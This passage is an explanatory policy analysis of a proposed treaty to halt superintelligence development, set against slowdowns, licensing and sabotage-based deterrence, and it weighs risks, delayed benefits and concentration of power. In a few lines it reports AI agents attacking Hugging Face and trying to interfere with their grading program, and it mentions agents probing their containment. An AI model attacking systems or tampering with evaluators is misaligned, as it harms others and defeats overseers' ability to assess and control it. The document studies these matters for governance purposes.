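A government could help hide chips from the inspectors it was supposed to assist. The draft also allows more limited foreign access to sensitive military and intelligence data centres. Armed forces would probably oppose the treaty without this concession, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts, but the concession makes checks weakest where a secret programme is most likely to be.

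The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Training across distant sites is inefficient because the connections are slow, and the draft's research rules are partly meant to keep it inefficient. If it became efficient, looking for large buildings would reveal much less of the training taking place.

**Research.** Ideas are harder to detect than chips, but few people can advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds are critical, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers the scarcity of experts, the need for computing power to test ideas, and the likely automation of AI research. Automation would weaken these checks because a project could need fewer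 people.

The draft agreement would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI companies have since given their models more of this research, which weakens that assumption. Checking that nobody uses a permitted model for forbidden research would be much harder than checking that nobody trains a new one, and the drafters do not know how well such checks could work.

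The treaty also lets factories keep making AI chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. A secret project then needs less and less time to reach the frontier where everyone else has stopped, which leaves other countries less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds only until month 18.9. That number depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the general point that a pause without a cap on chip production would grow more fragile over time supports a clause in the draft that lets the council set a yearly cap.

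### Whether states would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs both powers and, eventually, almost everyone else. The United States would have to give up its lead, and both would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable laboratories.

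The drafters reply that leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten their own countries. MIRI adds that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss creates it. It suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and later test inspection methods together. Other countries would have a reason to join because only members could buy AI chips freely. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

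This reply assumes that leaders would come to see the danger much as MIRI does. A president who thought superintelligence was probably safe and would bring a decisive military advantage might take the risk. Even strong fear may not be enough, since governments had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and still did not adopt the 1946 plans for international control. The early stages are more realistic, because a government could find them useful without believing that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

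### How far down the limits reach

The draft would ban training that companies already do routinely. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the draft's limit of 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above a set limit. MIRI's draft has the lowest limit of the four, and the highest two are a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP.

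The rules would also affect universities. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would need monitoring, and MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The research restrictions would affect many more people because they cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They would rather regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They add that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, that laboratories could keep using their chips remotely, and that the treaty encourages research on specific applications.

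The case for a low limit depends partly on how well the research ban works. MIRI reports that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and none of them caused anything like extinction. A limit ten times lower therefore leaves a safety margin. If the ban worked perfectly, a limit of 10²⁵ might be safe enough and would restrict much less. The drafters do not expect it to work perfectly, so the lower limit is sensible on their assumptions. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year, they would use up the tenfold margin in about two years, so the lower limit gives governments only a little more time to fix a failing ban.

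### Whether licensed force could start a war

The draft allows a member to attack when it has "credible evidence" that a country is building superintelligence or is about to start. Such evidence could be wrong, partly because satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The target might also have allies or nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

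The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments might use force with or without a treaty, and that clear rules would deter violations and restrain attackers. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or overthrow a government. MIRI adds that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would give governments alternatives to war. A country accused of a violation, for example, would have to answer within five days.

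Clear rules could make a war through misunderstanding less likely, and a small country would probably take the threat of attack seriously. But the council would judge afterwards whether an attack was justified, and because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. An attack may also leave inspectors knowing less, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did in 2025.

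Force is least useful against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. If either broke the treaty, the other could not bomb its data centres without risking nuclear war. Between them, the treaty would therefore depend mainly on both governments believing that a superintelligence would kill their own people too.

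## What a halt would cost in delayed benefits and concentrated power

The 2025 draft agreement would stop work on superintelligence but leave existing models running and let an agency exempt safe applications such as medical AI. Its drafters believe this would preserve much of what AI offers. Whether they are right depends on how much of AI's benefit would require more capable general models rather than systems that already exist or need little computation.

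### Benefits that would survive

A halt would not affect two of the best-tested medical and scientific uses of AI, breast screening and weather forecasting, which rely on small, specialised models. A Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, with screening in which software selected the X-rays that needed a second reader. According to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, screening with the software detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of lives saved is less certain. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

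The use of AI in drug discovery is at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the result needs confirmation.

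The draft's computation limits would affect some biology models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft would start to require permission. But EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ESM3, which designs proteins, slightly more than the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At roughly six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit.

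Future models of this size would need an exemption, and the agency might hesitate to grant one. In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same capability might help someone design a virus that infects people.

Existing general models would also stay in use. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an assistant based on GPT-3 helped 5,172 customer-support workers solve 15 per cent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbot users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time, with no measurable change in earnings.

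These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. A halt that began now would leave far more capable models available, and companies would keep finding uses for them for years.

### Benefits that would wait

A halt would delay anything that requires more capable general models, but estimates of the effects of this delay are almost entirely forecasts. General models have improved, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It is much harder to predict how many diseases further improvements would cure, or when.

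Prominent forecasts of AI's benefits differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this vision inspired, though he thinks Amodei is being reckless. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in a 2025 paper that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. A ten-year halt would cost less than one ordinary year of economic growth if Acemoglu is right, but would postpone treatments that could save millions of lives a year if Amodei is.

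The forecasts differ so much partly because they concern different technologies. Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over a small share of existing tasks, while Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei also runs a company that would profit from building it. Even with such a system, clinical trials would take time, and Insilico Medicine's drug still has to go through larger trials.

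### A few years against humanity's long future

Supporters of delay often argue that humanity loses almost nothing by waiting. In the best-known version of this argument, Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, 1 per cent of its future is 10 million years. By this reasoning, a halt of a few decades is trivial if it lowers the risk at all.

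The calculation gives people who might live in the distant future the same weight as people alive now, and it ignores other dangers during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, against the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that AGI might have prevented. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the overall risk by more than the wait adds. Binder was surprised by how easily launching with a risk of a few per cent turned out to be the best choice. Leaders who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which Binder finds worrying.

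In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judges when to build superintelligence only by the effects on people already alive. About 62 million of them die each year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody. The break-even value of *x* is 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even value would be 33 per cent.

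A more realistic version lets researchers lower the risk before launch. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for a range of assumptions, including these:

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| **20%** | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
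| **50%** | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, which is why the best wait is only eight months.

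In general, Bostrom's formula favours launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*),

where *m₀* is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. For a cut of 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105, and the formula gives 18.6 per cent. Bostrom's calculation would therefore accept nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody.

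The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the best choice under the same formula would be to wait until the risk had fallen to 6.4 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that would take almost 11 years instead of eight months. No evidence shows that a superintelligence could give people 1,400 years, so most of the case for hurrying depends on a guess about future medicine.

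Bostrom also varies other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. Giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people shortens the wait, because they gain most from an early launch.

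Progress in ordinary medicine could greatly reduce the harm done by waiting. Suppose people became confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. He says little about how likely this is, but the likelihood matters a great deal for a halt that permits medical AI, because the permitted tools might help develop such treatments.

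Bostrom also advises developers to move quickly until they have the system they intend to launch, and then to wait for months or a few years before launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one of his examples, the system is five years away and would carry a 50 per cent risk on arrival if research made no progress before then. The best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. The draft agreement would stop development much earlier. If its drafters are right that nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous, Bostrom's pause could begin too late.

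### Objections to counting only the living

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a small chance of extinction. Finally, he objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of eight billion people. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of them should agree first.

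A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. If any of them had lost, nobody would be alive today.

Bostrom replied that he considers this one element of a more complicated judgement, not the correct moral view overall. On consent, he said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who makes it. He conceded that people will probably quote the paper carelessly in support of going faster. The copy of the paper on his website says it is "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the online forum version says only that this is "plausible".

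Another commenter defended the focus on living people by noting that people have fewer children than they used to and keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite decades of climate warnings. This suggests that people care less about distant generations than about their own families, but not that they are indifferent to extinction. Governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, which would be pointless if only living people mattered.

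### The power of whoever controls the chips

Bostrom finds a temporary pause by the leading company alone relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause may be too short. When a leader pauses alone in Gan's model, a rival overtakes it after about 12 months. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the leader also has 12 months to spare, but would need 35.5 months of safety research to bring the danger below the chosen ceiling. These numbers depend on the models' assumptions, but they illustrate why people who want a pause of several years usually propose a treaty with inspectors and penalties.

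The pseudonymous writer thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that such a regime could cause a disaster of its own. The argument runs as follows:

1. A strict halt requires somebody to control the world's supply of computing power.
2. Computing power is a very important resource, and the controls would have to be severe, so whoever ran them would hold great power.
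3. At a time when democracies are weakening, political leaders could use that power to make their own rule permanent.
4. Permanent authoritarian rule could involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

He thinks that these added risks are probably greater than the risks a halt would remove, but gives no estimate of either.

The usual reply is that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. thedavidsj answers that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so stopping only the dangerous ones requires looking at what customers are computing. thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would detect dangerous uses while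 protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there is probably none.

This objection is strong against any system that monitors everything people do with AI, but weaker against limits on very large training runs, because most businesses and individuals never train a large model. The author himself accepts some export controls and rules that make chip sellers check their customers. The 2025 draft falls in between, because it also covers fairly small clusters and the publication of research.

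Dividing control of the agency can reduce the danger of concentrated power. Because the draft's council needs the consent of both the United States and China, neither could easily turn the agency against the other. But this would do little to protect Americans or Chinese from their own governments, and the two powers might share an interest in keeping everyone else behind.

Governments could also give an agency only the powers it needs. For example, it might keep a register of chips and inspect data centres but own no models and command no troops, and its authority would lapse unless members renewed it every few years. The IAEA and the OPCW have inspected dangerous industries for decades without gaining power over the governments that fund them. Bostrom describes an agreement, much less intrusive than the draft, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed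 period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. However, that period could end before researchers had made AI safe.

Without a halt, AI could also lead to permanent authoritarian rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent. A halt that came before such systems existed would preserve this check on power. Judging a halt therefore requires comparing the risk of tyranny with and without one, and thedavidsj mainly discusses the risk with one.

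A halt that exempted the armed forces could both delay benefits and concentrate power. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies into secret military programmes, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. He thinks a worldwide ban with effective inspection might avoid this, but would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. The system for enforcing it might also lead towards global totalitarian rule.

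### A break-even test

A halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the sum of the risk that the regime adds and the harm from delay. To compare the three, the examples below measure each in points, where one point is a loss as bad as a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risks.

| Example | Fall in catastrophe risk | Risk added by the regime | Cost of delay | Balance |
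|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest risk, fairly safe regime** | 6 (from 10% to 4%) | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| **Modest risk, dangerous regime** | 6 (from 10% to 4%) | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| **Modest risk, ten-year delay, counting only the living** | 6 (from 10% to 4%) | 3 | 21 | −18 |
| **Extreme risk, ten-year delay, counting only the living** | 70 (from 90% to 20%) | 3 | 17 | +50 |

The first two examples differ only in how dangerous the regime is. That danger probably grows the longer the regime lasts. If a regime had a 0.3 per cent chance each year of turning into permanent tyranny, it would add about 3 percentage points of risk over ten years and 6 over twenty. A halt that passes the test at first could therefore fail if governments kept extending it.

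The delay costs of 21 and 17 points come from Bostrom's life expectancies. At today's death rate, about 22 per cent of people now alive would die during a ten-year halt and lose nearly all of the 1,400 years he hopes for. The figure is smaller in the fourth example because the later launch still has a 20 per cent chance of failing, in which case people who died during the halt would have gained nothing by surviving it. If success would add only 20 years of life, the figure in the third example falls from 21 points to about 7. For somebody who gives full weight to humanity's long future, the main drawback of waiting is the chance of some other catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and superintelligence would have removed it, the delay cost over ten years is about one point.

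The two camps therefore disagree about all three inputs. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so a halt could prevent an enormous loss and would pass the test even with Bostrom's delay costs. People who put the risk at a few per cent expect so little benefit from a halt that a modest danger of tyranny would outweigh it, so they can reject one even if they give full weight to future generations. Supporters of a halt would answer that the regime might add less danger of tyranny than its critics fear, or even reduce that danger if AI is the greater threat to democracy.

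The fall in risk from a halt must also be measured against the best alternative. If tests and safeguards could lower a risk from 10 per cent to 6 per cent without a halt, a halt that lowered it to 4 per cent would reduce the risk by only two more percentage points.

### How alignment difficulty and time change the choice

A global moratorium has two main alternatives. One is cooperative development, in which several companies continue under regulation and governments promote defences against misuse. The other is a race for strategic advantage, in which the United States and its allies take close control of AI development and try to build a safe system before anyone else. The best choice depends largely on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to do nearly all the work that people do at a computer. The table assumes that governments could carry out any of the three strategies.

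| Difficulty of alignment | Less than 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only a year or two remains | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Moderate** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with close oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| **Very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

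If alignment is very hard, it does not matter who wins an AI race, because nobody could control the resulting system. A moratorium would then prevent the largest loss. If alignment is easy, most of the remaining danger comes from misuse and conflict, and a moratorium would delay large benefits for a smaller gain in safety. If dangerous AI is decades away, researchers may solve even hard problems while companies continue under ordinary regulation, so the case for giving anyone control over the world's chips is much weaker.

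These entries are judgements, and the assumption that governments could carry out all three strategies favours the moratorium. Cooperative development is the easiest to adopt because it extends existing laws and institutions, while a moratorium needs agreement between rivals who distrust each other. Someone who thinks a moratorium has little chance of succeeding might prefer another strategy even if alignment is hard.

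Uncertainty also makes it valuable to be able to change course. Governments that begin with cooperative development can tighten the rules into a moratorium if alignment proves harder than they hoped. A race is much harder to reverse, because each side will have built up its forces and learned to distrust the other. Ending a moratorium is also dangerous if chips and training methods kept improving during it. Developers could then make a sudden leap in capability, and society would have had no experience with the models in between.

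## Slower and narrower controls proposed for AI

Several proposals would restrict AI without halting it. AI companies could agree to slow down together. Governments could license the most powerful models and let an international body inspect the licensing. Rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Governments could also impose few limits now but prepare to impose them later.

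### Slowing down together

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

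In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing frontier AI development, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control them. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

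Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he believes that one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models in the meantime. He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as those of the research organisation METR, work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
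2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such a deal, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States seeks agreements with China while keeping its chip controls. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

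The companies would make most of the decisions at first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would give the government a larger role, including through a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

### Why one company gains little by slowing alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can risk slowing down alone. A simple model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It was designed for two states racing to build superintelligence, but the same arithmetic applies to companies.

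Suppose two evenly matched companies each choose to race or to go slowly enough to be completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each company 1. A company that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If only one company races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. The model's formulas then give Company A these average payoffs:

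| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **Company A races** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The 0.57, for example, is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15). Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28. Both would prefer the 0.50 they could get by slowing together.

If A slows while B races, A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, so A loses most of its influence over the outcome. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the likely winner is still racing.

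Verification makes cheating less profitable. Suppose both companies promise to slow down, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other company to start racing on equal terms. Cheating is then worth 0.57 × (1 − *q*) + 0.28 × *q*, which is less than 0.50 once *q* is above about 24 per cent. So even fairly weak inspection could sustain the agreement if it worked quickly. If the cheat had gained enough of a lead to expect 0.45 after being caught, inspectors would need to catch cheating about 60 per cent of the time.

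If the companies consider a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, neither wants to race against a rival that is slowing down. Each would still race against a racing rival until the ratio reached about 8.9. Between those two values, inspectors only need to show each company that the other is slowing down; they don't need to deter either from racing.

The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check, above all the 15 per cent, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model has only two players, who each choose once, and the team expects that more players would make restraint harder.

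*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a two-player game made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round instead of one, but raised the risk of a setback in which a winner would lose everything. The game may exaggerate the temptation to develop unsafely, because unsafe choices had a higher payoff in each round even when both players made them.

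### Whether anyone can measure the speed of AI progress

Inspectors can enforce a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement only if they can measure that speed. Amodei compares his proposed limit to SALT, the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped long-range missiles. Aditya Sinha replies in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power.

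Embedded evaluators are the best answer to this problem because they could check things that satellite images can't show, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems do without human review. But their value depends on their access and independence. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Sinha points out that bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the regulator, not the bank. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A government could solve much of this by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for them.

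The American Conservative also argues that a slowdown would create a cartel, protecting Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that could not afford to comply. This is a fair objection to a private agreement among the leading companies, but it is weaker against a law that covers only frontier models, since a newcomer would face the rules only once it had nearly caught up.

China is harder to fit into the plan, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while using chip controls to stay ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap makes the weaker side more inclined to race, since it will probably lose if it plays safe. If the leader would win 80 per cent of the time when both sides slowed, it would agree to slow at almost any estimate of the danger. The weaker side would refuse unless a catastrophe were about 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, compared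 with 1.6 times if the sides were equal.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain limits on both countries. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions without such a deal. That lead may justify a delay of a few months, but its length is too uncertain to support a slowdown of several years.

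### Licences and international inspectors

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Amodei's proposed legislation comes close to this. According to Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block training or release through a procedure set out in law.

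Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues described an international version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, and each country would write them into law and license its own developers. The organisation's inspectors would audit the national regulator, not each company. Countries that passed would refuse to import products containing AI from countries that failed, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

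The system borrows from civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force, which checks whether countries do enough against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those that do not. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country on the list loses capital inflows worth 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Losing access to markets can therefore put strong pressure on a government without a threat of force.

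That pressure works best on small and medium-sized economies. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so shutting out either would be expensive for other countries. Both would have to want the system. They might have good reason to, since it would stop a third country from attracting reckless developers with lax rules.

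The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body that works with the United Nations and has wider legitimacy than a group of democracies. Having more members would make the rules harder to dismiss as a Western scheme, but slower to change.

More basically, licensing depends on reliable safety tests, and nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. In July the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to interfere with the program grading them. A regulator might approve a dangerous model, or refuse a harmless one for fear of blame.

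Regulators could copy NIH's graded rules for recombinant DNA. If a model's abilities were uncertain, its licence could require better security, closer monitoring or a smaller first release, and the regulator could relax these conditions as evidence came in. This works only if containment holds, which was much easier to establish for weakened bacteria than it is for AI agents that can search for flaws in their containment.

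Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal. Armed forces would probably refuse to let inspectors examine it, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, so the exemption makes an agreement more likely. But a government could then continue its most dangerous project by moving it to the defence ministry.

The United States already has something like licensing, without a law establishing it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic's models, which the Center for American Progress calls a stark contradiction of that promise. A licensing law would at least set out the standard companies had to meet and how they could appeal.

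### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their plan needs neither a treaty nor an inspectorate. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and reason as follows:

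1. If one state builds a superintelligence and controls it, it may be able to dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.
3. They also have the means, because a frontier AI project depends on large data centres, a great deal of electricity and a few hundred key people.
4. A state that expects its rivals to wreck the project has little to gain from starting it.

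Each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, and would rely on its spies to detect this. Ordinary AI development could continue, since the threat applies only to a bid for dominance. A state that saw such a bid would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as having insiders corrupt training data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten a wider war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

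Sabotage lowers a lone racer's expected payoff from the 0.57 shown in the payoff table. The plan's main attraction is that it does this without requiring the two sides to agree on anything.

Critics doubt that governments could recognise when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that a state watching its rival's data centres could miss a breakthrough in software, or mistake harmless work for a dangerous project. A missed breakthrough would make the threat of sabotage useless, and a false alarm could start a war. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need an earlier and clearer red line. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the danger is visible.

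Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in the same publication that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds. A state that does not know exactly where the threshold is may stay further from it. They also expect intelligence agencies to penetrate AI companies fairly easily. One possible threshold is the point at which AI systems run AI research by themselves. But Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process was already beginning across the industry, and a gradual start gives rivals no obvious moment to strike.

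A state also could not easily trust its rival's restraint. If American hackers crippled a Chinese project, China would have no assurance that the United States would stop its own. China would have to be able to cripple the American project in return, and each government would have to keep that ability as the other's defences improved. An attack meant only to prevent superintelligence would also look much like one meant to win the economic competition.

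Sabotage may only delay a determined government. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. AI developers could also keep copies of a partly trained model at several sites. Repeated sabotage might still cause a useful delay, but the plan includes little about how either side would use that time to reach a safer position without also negotiating.

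### Preparing to act later

The legal researchers Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to restrict AI very little for now but spend heavily on the ability to restrict it later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows what the best rules would be, but competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will be too late.

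Existing governments would therefore take several steps at once:

- require frontier developers to report on their models, and protect employees who disclose dangers
- hire and train people who can test models before release
- share information about capabilities and risks with close allies
- write legal definitions that regulators can update without a new law
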